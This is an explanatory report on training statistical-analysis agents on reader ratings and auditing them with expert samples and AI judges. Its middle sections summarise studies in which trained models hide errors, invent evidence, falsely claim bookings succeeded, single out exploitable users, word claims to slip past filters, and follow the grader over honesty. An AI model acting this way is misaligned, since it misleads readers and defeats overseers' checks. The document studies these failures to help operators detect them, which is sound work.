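A report's reader reacts to the result of a long process, rather than to one message as a chatbot's user does. Zhang (2026) says in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that agents commonly take from ten to more than 100 turns on a task. Common training methods give every part of the run the same credit, so dozens of correct actions after a mistake at turn 3 receive the same penalty as the mistake.

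Suppose the agent takes 300 steps to produce the bus-fare report. At step 12 it chooses the neighbourhood with the closed factory for comparison, and at step 290 it draws an unusually clear chart. Readers like the chart and the report scores higher than the other drafts, so the update makes all 300 steps more likely, including step 12.

This can average out over many reports, because unfair comparisons will also appear in reports that readers dislike, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose a fair comparison raises approval by five percentage points, and everything else about a report makes approval vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The operator would need about 130 reports with a fair comparison and 130 with an unfair one before the difference was twice its standard error.

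Researchers have developed many ways to assign credit more precisely, such as returning to a step, trying a different action and seeing how the final reward changes. Zhang's survey of 69 papers finds that current methods have been tested only on runs of 5 to 30 turns, and that assigning credit under uncertain rewards, such as user satisfaction, is largely unsolved. Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about Cursor's coding agent. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

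Better credit assignment would not by itself make ratings a better guide to statistical quality. If leaving out an awkward specification raised a report's ratings, perfect credit assignment would identify the omission as the cause, and training would reinforce it.

Written comments can help more because they can point to a particular mistake. In training, Liu and colleagues assumed that each complaint was about the chatbot's latest answer, but acknowledge that some users may have meant an earlier one. With a report, the operator can trace a checked comment to the step where the error began.

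Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to train on a single step. The engineers insert a short hint where the agent went wrong, such as a list of available tools after it tried to use one that didn't exist. At that step only, they train the agent so that its likelihood of taking each action without the hint moves closer to its likelihood with the hint. In the bus fare example, the hint at step 12 might be "Check whether a large employer closed in any comparison neighbourhood." The agent would then learn to make that check without a reminder. Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on readers' comments.

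### Letting ratings affect only the presentation

If one model does the analysis and another writes the report, training can also follow the earlier suggestion to freeze the analysis and have readers judge only its presentation.

*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) trained a research agent in two stages like this. It first trained a planner to decide what to investigate, with rewards that depended only on the plan. It then held the planner fixed and trained the part that carries out the plan and writes the answer. Each part had its own small set of added parameters. The agent scored 5.1 to 8.0 points higher than comparable open systems on tests of long answers, so dividing the work doesn't have to make reports worse. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) also gives separate rewards for planning, retrieval, writing and the decision to stop. Both systems show that a reward can apply to one part of the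 work, though neither was trained on readers' ratings.

For an analysis agent, the process could be:

1. The analysis model finishes its work and saves the estimates, the log of specifications, the limitations and the conclusion that its recorded rule allows.
2. The writing model produces several versions of the report from that file.
3. Software rejects any version that changes a number, strengthens the conclusion or omits a required limitation.
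4. Randomly chosen readers compare the remaining versions, and their choices train only the writing model.

Jiang and colleagues used similar comparisons for advertisements, training on pairs that had the same picture, title and audience and differed only in their text. Pairs of reports based on one analysis would work the same way.

The two models need separate parameters, because training a shared model only on the writing steps can still change how it analyses data. The operator should also keep popular reports out of the analysis model's prompt. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, yet the chatbot's average rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of the earlier conversation. An analysis model that first reads its most popular reports could imitate them in the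 same way.

A writing model trained on approval may still learn to mislead without breaking any of the software's rules, for example by putting the estimate in the first sentence and the uncertainty in the tenth. The operator can guard against this with the comprehension question suggested earlier. Suppose one version gets 80% approval, but only 55% of its readers correctly identify what the report found, while another gets 70% approval and 85% of its readers answer correctly. If approval counts only when at least 80% of readers understood the finding, the second version scores higher.

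## How training for approval or engagement can produce deception

An agent trained for approval can learn to hide the uncertainty in its reports without anyone asking it to, because its reward doesn't depend on whether readers end up with true beliefs. Deception here means earning reward by leaving people with false beliefs, whether or not the agent intends to mislead them.

Researchers have studied the problem in chatbots, computer programs, sales pitches and news posts. None of the experiments described here used statistical reports, so applying their results to an analysis agent is an extrapolation.

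### Why hiding an error can pay better than fixing it

In the running example, 200 of an agent's 1,000 reports contain a serious statistical error. Suppose readers notice the error in 100 of those 200. They approve of a report 80% of the time if they see nothing wrong and 40% of the time if they notice an error. The agent can raise its approval rate by making fewer errors or by making its errors harder to notice.

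| | Faulty reports | Reports with an error that readers notice | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 100 | 76% |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 100 | 50 | 78% |
| The agent hides every error | 200 | 0 | 80% |

Hiding the errors raises approval twice as much as halving them. Removing all 200 errors would also bring approval to 80%, so an agent that makes no errors gets the same reward as one whose errors nobody sees.

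Training can reinforce only what the agent already produces, so it also picks up common ways of raising approval sooner than rare ones. Suppose one draft in 500 uses a fairer comparison, and one in 20 leaves out a caveat that would have made readers suspicious. If both changes raise approval by the same amount, training at first reinforces the omission 25 times as often.

Training for approval can reward failure even when the agent is not persuasive. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small language models each night on the attempts from that day that seemed to have pleased their simulated users. In one set of tasks, customers saw the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer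 had thanked the agent.

In a shopping task, users knew whether they had got the right product. For two weeks, four of five runs using the best version of the model that read their reactions stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, although performance had faded by day 60. The two tasks differed in other ways too, but the contrast fits the argument. Readers of the bus-fare report are like the customer who can't see the database.

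### People who judged answers and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks and models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even for 2024.

In the first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study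 had checked programs similarly, by writing two or three simple tests.

The researchers then recruited people to judge the outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to the questions, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

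| | Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. With the first reward, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

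The question-answering model had already invented evidence before training, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant, but after training its inventions were more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programming model began to write tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the code passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

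An analysis agent might similarly learn to support a weak finding with precise figures from loosely related studies, or to describe its method in a way that discourages readers from working through it. A lay reader with three minutes and no access to the data would be less likely to notice either tactic than Wen and colleagues' evaluators were.

The researchers also trained models on whether the answer or program was correct. Correctness improved, and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. The deception therefore came from rewarding convincing outputs whether or not they were correct, not from reinforcement learning itself.

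### A serious objection to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's code and argue that its set-up made deception much more likely than it would be in ordinary training. The reward models for the question task did not receive the passage, so they could not check answers against it. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, that beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could only guess and then argue persuasively for its guess.

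Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This is strong evidence against the original result for that version of the task. It is less conclusive about the other two versions because Chandna and colleagues did not retrain either model, although they found that the programming model had also received about a third of its problems in shortened form. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing people would have found the corrected model's remaining mistakes.

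Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often cannot check everything. It is debatable whether this describes how companies train chatbots, but it describes reader ratings quite accurately. Readers judge a report without seeing the data, much as the reward model judged arguments without seeing the passage. The agent may also face a question it cannot answer from its data, such as how a change in bus fares affected employment in a city where a factory closed the same year. A truthful report would say that the effect is unclear, but readers may prefer a confident guess.

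The reward in the corrected experiment came from the votes of ordinary chatbot users. Training on it made the model more accurate once the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. Approval can therefore teach an agent to do better work, but the conditions are demanding.

### Users who could be misled

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) directly studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot in repeated rounds of KTO, which learns from outputs labelled good or bad. Other language models simulated the users and rated the responses.

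Users asked the chatbot to book something, sought support for a harmful habit, wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, or raised a political question. The researchers expected problems in all four kinds of conversation and designed the feedback so that harmful responses could earn a high reward. The chatbot had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start, but within a few rounds of training it was behaving harmfully in all four.

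The booking conversations most resemble a published analysis. The chatbot's booking tool failed, but users could not see this, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to keep asking questions as if nothing had gone wrong. An analysis agent has similar options when its main finding disappears after it changes the control variables. It can report the finding anyway, steer the report towards a different question, or describe the data at length without mentioning the failed check.

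In another experiment, the researchers made only some users exploitable, meaning that they gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Each conversation began with information about the user's character. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Everyone who reads a published report sees the same text, but an agent can infer something about its readers from the topic. The agent could learn to be careful on most topics and to overstate its findings on the few where readers reward that. If 2% of its reports were misleading for this reason, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing none of them. An operator would need to sample about 150 reports to reduce that chance to 5%.

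### Safeguards that helped, failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. These examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. But they raised the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.

The second safeguard was an AI judge that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the judge worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less able to recognise as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar risk, that training models to produce true statements can reward deception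 that is harder to detect.

A filter against false statements might have the same effect on an analysis agent. An agent that can no longer write "cheaper fares created 3,000 jobs" might write "after fares fell, 3,000 more people were in work". The second sentence can be true even if the fares had nothing to do with the increase, but many readers will take it to mean the same as the first.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were also poor at detecting the problem. Chatbots that had learned to exploit users often scored no worse on them than before, and when only 2% of users had been exploitable during training, there was no difference in scores. The harmful behaviour appeared in conversations like those used in training, which the public tests did not contain.

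The chatbot's stated reasoning did not reliably reveal the harm either. When the researchers had it reason privately before responding, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. An operator who asks an agent why it left out a caveat may likewise get a sensible answer, such as that the caveat would have confused people.

### Engagement as a training target

Approval at least reflects an opinion of the report. Engagement metrics such as clicks, reading time, shares and return visits measure attention, and people can click on or share a report without believing it or even reading it. Readers usually click before they have seen the analysis, so a click can't reflect whether the analysis is sound.

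Suppose 100,000 people see a link to the bus-fare report under one of two headlines, and everyone who clicks also votes.

| Headline | People who click | Approval among them | Thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No clear change in employment after bus fares fell" | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 |
| "Cheaper buses create jobs" | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |

The cautious headline has the higher approval rate, but the confident one gets more clicks and more thumbs up. An operator who rewards the number of thumbs up therefore partly rewards engagement, even if nobody intended it.

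Each measure of engagement would favour different habits:

- Clicks favour headlines that promise more than the analysis supports.
- Reading time favours reports that are long or that delay the answer.
- Shares favour findings that alarm or anger people, and an agent that picks its own questions could find more of these by writing about crime and disease.
- Return visits favour stories that never quite reach a conclusion, such as a weekly update on a trend that is mostly noise.

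Nobody has yet tested these predictions about reports, but Meta's training on hearts did produce more goodbyes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to the more general difficulty that what people want in the moment, including more engagement, can differ from what they say they want after reflection.

### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the version most of them preferred. In the more successful method, called text feedback, the model also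 learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

The models had instructions to stay truthful. For each task, another AI model checked messages about 1,024 new items against the original material and flagged harmful ones. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
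| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, which can make small absolute changes sound large. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's fell by 28.9%, from about 80 posts to 57, although its posts also became more popular. Even then, Llama's posts contained disinformation more often than Qwen's.

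Several of the other changes are small enough that chance could explain them. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine to 13. Still, nine of the ten figures in the table went up, which would be surprising if training had no effect.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and similar details instead of a biography. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. Disinformation on social media rose by 77% for Qwen trained with text feedback, but fell in the other three combinations of model and training method.

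To test whether real people shared the simulated audience's tastes, the researchers showed participants pairs of product descriptions written by Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so its overall preference closely matched theirs.

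The share of misleading pitches rose by only about one in 300, far too little to explain the trained model's six-point advantage. Most of the gain must have come from something other than misleading people, perhaps a livelier style, and some extra misrepresentation came with it. Training might likewise improve the writing in an agent's reports in ways that readers rightly appreciate while making the claims slightly less accurate, and the approval rate would reflect only the improvement.

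Some of the distortions would be easy to catch. One original article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post said 80. Software that compares every number in a report with the output of the analysis would find that mismatch. It would not catch vague praise such as "made from high-quality materials", which another trained model added to a product pitch. The equivalent in a report on bus fares might be calling a 0.5% rise in employment "substantial" or a single city's experience "a model for the country".

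### Models that learn to follow the grader

In the experiments so far, models learned particular ways of pleasing an audience. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to observe, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

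The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards differ from what OpenAI's leadership wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while the leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should behave very differently.

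In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Without the invented documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so the documents' larger effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

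Højmark and colleagues also gave the models beliefs about harmless matters, such as whether the grader and the users preferred single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. The change between versions was much smaller when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This difference makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

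The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the method took a lot of adjustment to work. The o3 run also used automated graders rather than readers. If the result carries over, an analysis agent trained on ratings might estimate what the people rating a particular report would like, as well as repeat the charts and phrases that earned a thumbs-up before. It could then describe its failed specifications in full when it expects a statistician to rate the report, and put them in an appendix when it expects bus passengers to rate it.

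Withholding information about the raters may help. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will score it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. An operator can avoid telling the agent which reports will go to readers, which will go to auditors, and who those people are. The agent may still guess some of this from the topic.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

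Much of this research used simulated users, which is the most obvious objection to it. El and Zou accept that real people can draw on outside knowledge and may punish a model for making things up. A resident who knows about the closed factory might do so. But large experiments with real people have also found a conflict between what works on an audience and what is accurate.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which AI models argued for a position on a political issue. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after, and used the results of 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. An AI system could then write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive.

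This raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points for openly available models. The average gain for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. Across the experiments, the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to persuade. Under this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but fewer than ten under other instructions. An agent trained to persuade might therefore write reports that look more rigorous because they contain more figures and references, even though a larger share of those figures and references are wrong.

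These models were told to persuade, and they were rewarded for changing people's opinions rather than for getting a thumbs-up. Conversations were also 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text, so a published report may have less influence than a chatbot. The experiments resolve the objection about simulated people, but they don't show how far ordinary ratings would move an agent in the same direction.

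Another objection is that the models were small or old. Wen and colleagues, Williams and colleagues, and El and Zou mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and today's best models are far more capable. However, Williams and colleagues found the same problems in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and o3 was a leading model when OpenAI released it. Greater capability could still make deception more or less likely. A capable agent can find a sound analysis more often, which gives it an honest way to earn approval, as in the corrected question-answering experiment. But it can also write a better defence of an unsound analysis. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often readers can tell sound analyses from unsound ones.

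The strongest objection is that the settings were deliberately easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues chose conversations in which they expected trouble, and they describe the feedback in one of the four settings as unrealistic. Such experiments show that training will produce a deceptive strategy if one earns better feedback, but not how often deception earns better ratings from real readers, or how large the effect would be compared with the honest improvements that readers also reward. Even Chandna and colleagues, who reject much of Wen and colleagues' evidence, accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed AI systems to mislead people.

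Whether training on reader ratings leads an agent to deceive probably depends on the part of the work. An agent has little to gain by deceiving readers about things they can check for themselves. But readers can't check other things, such as how many specifications the agent tried. In those cases, the conditions are much like those of the failed booking, except that they arise without an experimenter setting them up.

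## Checking ratings against expert audits, rubrics and later outcomes

To find out how often an agent makes errors that readers can't see, an operator needs evidence other than ratings.

| Evidence | Cost and speed | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Cheap, takes minutes | Figures that do not match the output | An unfair comparison, which gives the same wrong estimate every time |
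| AI judge with a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) | Cheap, takes minutes | Missing caveats, unsupported claims | Faults outside the rubric or beyond the judge's knowledge |
| Expert audit | Expensive, takes hours or days | Poor methods, selective searches, overstated conclusions | Local facts, such as a factory closure |
| Later outcomes | Cost varies, takes months or years | Findings that do not hold up | Reports that were right by luck, or that made no testable claim |

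Rerunning the code is the obvious first check. It should start from the raw data on a clean machine, because saved intermediate files can hide a step that no longer works. The rerun shows whether the report describes what the agent did, but not whether the agent did the right thing. Selective replay, described earlier, reruns the agent itself and so also tests its search.

In an expert audit, a qualified person checks a report with access to the data, the code and the record of analyses. This is usually the closest an operator can get to measuring statistical quality, but the doctoral-level reviewers who assessed the immigration analyses often disagreed with each other. The operator should have two experts audit at least some of the same reports, and should hide the readers' ratings from both, since an auditor may go easier on a highly rated report.

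### Combining a cheap check with a few audits

Suppose an operator can afford to audit 100 of an agent's 1,000 reports. An AI judge reads all 1,000 and flags 80 of them (8%) as seriously flawed. The operator picks 100 reports at random for experts to audit. The experts find 20 flawed reports, while the AI judge flagged only nine of the same 100. The cheap check therefore understates the error rate in this sample by 11 points, and the operator can add that gap to the figure for all 1,000 reports:

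8% + (20% − 9%) = 19%

The answer is 19% rather than 20% because the sample contained a slightly higher share of flagged reports than the full set. By chance, it probably also contained a slightly higher share of flawed reports.

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version for combining a small set of reliable labels with a large set of machine predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. Let f be the cheap check's verdict on a report and Y the expert's, with 1 for flawed and 0 for sound. The simplest form, as in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), is:

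estimate = average of f over the large set + average of (Y − f) over the audited set

A biased check does not bias this estimate, because the second term measures the bias and removes it. But a check that flags the wrong reports makes the estimate noisier. With audits alone, the typical chance error in the 20% figure is 4.0 points. The corrected estimate has a typical error of 3.4 points if eight of the nine flagged reports in the sample are flawed, but 4.7 points if only three are, in which case the operator would have done better to use the audits alone.

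The remedy is to adjust how much the check counts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula with a weight λ, which in this example becomes:

estimate = 20% + λ × (8% − 9%)

With λ = 0 the operator relies on audits alone, and with λ = 1 the estimate is 19% again. *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to choose λ from the data that is essentially never worse than setting λ to 0 or 1. The best λ is about 0.76 for the useful check above and about 0.15 for the poor one, where it brings the typical error back to 4.0 points.

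At the best λ, the number of audits needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the check's verdicts and the experts'. The useful check has a correlation of 0.54, so using it means 29% fewer audits are needed.

Reader ratings can also reduce the number of expert audits needed, and the same formula gives the saving. In an earlier example, one reader rated each report, and readers approved of 70% of the sound reports and 65% of the faulty ones. The correlation between a thumbs-down and a serious error is then only about 0.04, so using the ratings saves about one audit in 500. Averaging many votes per report would help, but only with errors that readers can see.

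*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas that an operator can use to work out how many expert audits are needed. It warns against counting machine verdicts as expert verdicts, because this makes a study look more sensitive than it is and the operator would order too few audits.

### Why the audited reports must be a random sample

The correction assumes that the gap between the check and the experts is about the same in the audited reports as in the rest. Suppose the operator audits only the 80 flagged reports, and experts find 70 of them (87.5%) flawed. The formula then gives 8% + (87.5% − 100%) = −4.5%, which is impossible.

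Other samples produce errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the operator audits the 100 worst-rated reports, and experts find flaws in 40 while the check flags 12. The formula gives 8% + (40% − 12%) = 36%, which looks plausible but is nearly twice the true rate of 20%. Auditing the worst-rated reports is a good way to find errors to correct, but the operator has to keep those audits out of the estimate or weight each audited report according to how likely it was to be chosen.

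Software should randomly select the reports for expert audit after the agent has finished them, so that the agent can't take more care over the ones that experts will see.

Audits used to train the cheap check can't also measure its errors, because the check will do better on reports it was trained on. Setting some audits aside for measurement solves this, but then each expensive audit serves only one purpose. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, rotate the data instead. The operator might train the check on four fifths of the audits, measure its errors on the remaining fifth, and repeat this with a different fifth each time until every audit has served both purposes. Zrnic and Candès show that this gives more precise estimates than a fixed split.

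A correction also goes out of date when the agent changes. Suppose the operator trains the agent to avoid flags, and the flagged share falls from 8% to 2% because the agent has learned to word its errors differently. Adding the old gap of 11 points suggests that the error rate has dropped from 19% to 13%. But experts auditing a fresh random sample might still find errors in 20% of reports. Each new version of the agent therefore needs its own audits.

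### How well AI judges assess research reports

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 331 comparisons of reports written by AI research agents. Each comparison contained two to four reports on the same question, with fairly close scores and similar lengths, so that a model could not succeed by picking the longest. Some of the models were AI judges, which reason about the reports, and others were conventional reward models, which only output a score. The table shows how often a selection of them gave the right answer.

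| Model | Better of two | Best of three | Four in the right order | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 31% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81% | 85% | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 60% | 33% | 71% |
| Best conventional reward model | 66% | 70% | 48% | 64% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 4% | about a third |

The average includes two further tests. Most of these models date from 2025, so the best current judges would probably score higher.

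The "right answers" depend partly on AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports using rubrics for each question, and then three annotators who had or were studying for doctorates ranked the reports independently. The annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The researchers dropped comparisons the annotators could not agree on, and those where people completely disagreed with the AI scores. The second exclusion removed the cases where AI judges differ most from people, so 79% probably overstates how often a judge would match a person on an ordinary set of reports.

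The rubrics covered matters such as comprehensiveness, insight, readability and whether a report included key points. A report with an unfair comparison could do well on all of them, so they don't measure statistical quality.

Judges in the experiment were about 25 points more accurate at choosing between two reports when they saw both together than when they scored each separately. Separate scores tended to cluster at 80 and 85 out of 100, which produced many ties. Swapping the order of the reports changed accuracy by up to seven points, so an operator should run each comparison in both orders.

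Liu and colleagues also examined 52 wrong judgements from difficult cases. In 63.5% of them, the judge had used criteria that were not in the rubric. This is partly a disagreement about what matters, because the judges had to choose without seeing the rubric. Other errors would worry any operator:

- One judge preferred a report with no references because it gave specifics such as a "60.82% power reduction", while acknowledging that the citations might not be real.
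- Two judges dismissed a film's genuine box-office record as invented. They had misread a Chinese unit meaning 100 million as a billion, and did not know about the film.
- One judge preferred a report four times as long as its rival for its diagrams, code and headings, although the shorter one cited the official specification.

Using judges from several model families can reduce errors specific to one family, but not errors the families share, such as favoring precise figures. In earlier evidence, an AI judge often preferred repairs made without a user's comment, which suggests a similar bias toward polish.

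### Agreement with experts, and preference for their own work

An AI judge may look unreliable simply because experts disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had an automated system turn research ideas into experiments and reports. They then recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to judge ten pairs of reports, five people per pair, using the same criteria as a GPT-5.5 judge. The AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The AI judge matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

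A simple model shows how a judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert independently has a 70% chance of picking the report that most experts would favour. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always picked the favourite would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time. In this model, a score of 68% is close to the maximum for any judge.

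But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. The result also measures agreement rather than correctness, so if experts who read only the report miss a selective search, a judge that matches them perfectly will miss it too.

A model may also be a poor judge of work it can't do well itself. The research organisation Epoch AI grades models on tasks its staff do regularly, using the standards it sets for people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) acknowledge in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more effort than an ordinary benchmark, but it is closer to an expert audit. The leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on such tasks and found that none met the employee standard.

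Judges may also favour their own work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own output and sometimes increased it. An operator should therefore avoid using the same model to write and judge reports. It can also test a judge directly by mixing in human-written reports whose quality experts have already established.

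### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric can guide training as well as evaluation. The operator lists criteria, gives each a weight, and has an AI judge score how well a draft meets each one. The reward is the weighted average:

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is a criterion's weight and v is the draft's score on it, from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent writes two drafts about bus fares:

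| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that the neighbourhoods had similar job trends before the fare cut | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| States how many specifications the agent ran | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Says that the result comes from one city | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.67** | **0.50** |

Draft A scores higher on the rubric because it does better on the most heavily weighted criterion. If a reader prefers draft B, the operator can see why the two verdicts differ, which is hard to do with a single approval score.

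The usefulness of a rubric depends on its criteria. The AI judge in *O-Researcher* did not score correctness directly, and the model's responses grew steadily longer during training. The added length may reflect more thorough research or more padding, and a judge that rewards comprehensiveness can't easily tell which. General criteria also predict experts' preferences poorly, so researchers have generated a separate rubric for each question.

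### Rubrics learned from human preferences

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that reproduce people's choices between reports. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, and each pair received three verdicts. Two verdicts on the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time.

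For each question, the model in training wrote several rubrics, and an AI judge used each one to score both reports. A rubric received +1 if the report that experts had preferred scored higher, and −1 otherwise. Rubrics also received some reward for looking coherent and complete to an AI judge. The table shows how often several methods picked the preferred report in pairs not used in training.

| Method | Accuracy |
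|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 comparing the reports directly | 59.9% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% |
| Rubrics from the trained model | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance. The trained model's rubrics also worked better as training rewards. A research agent scored 41.8 on a benchmark of long reports before this training, 42.9 after training with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the trained model's rubrics. AI judges scored the reports on comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, so the gain is not evidence that the agent made fewer factual or statistical errors.

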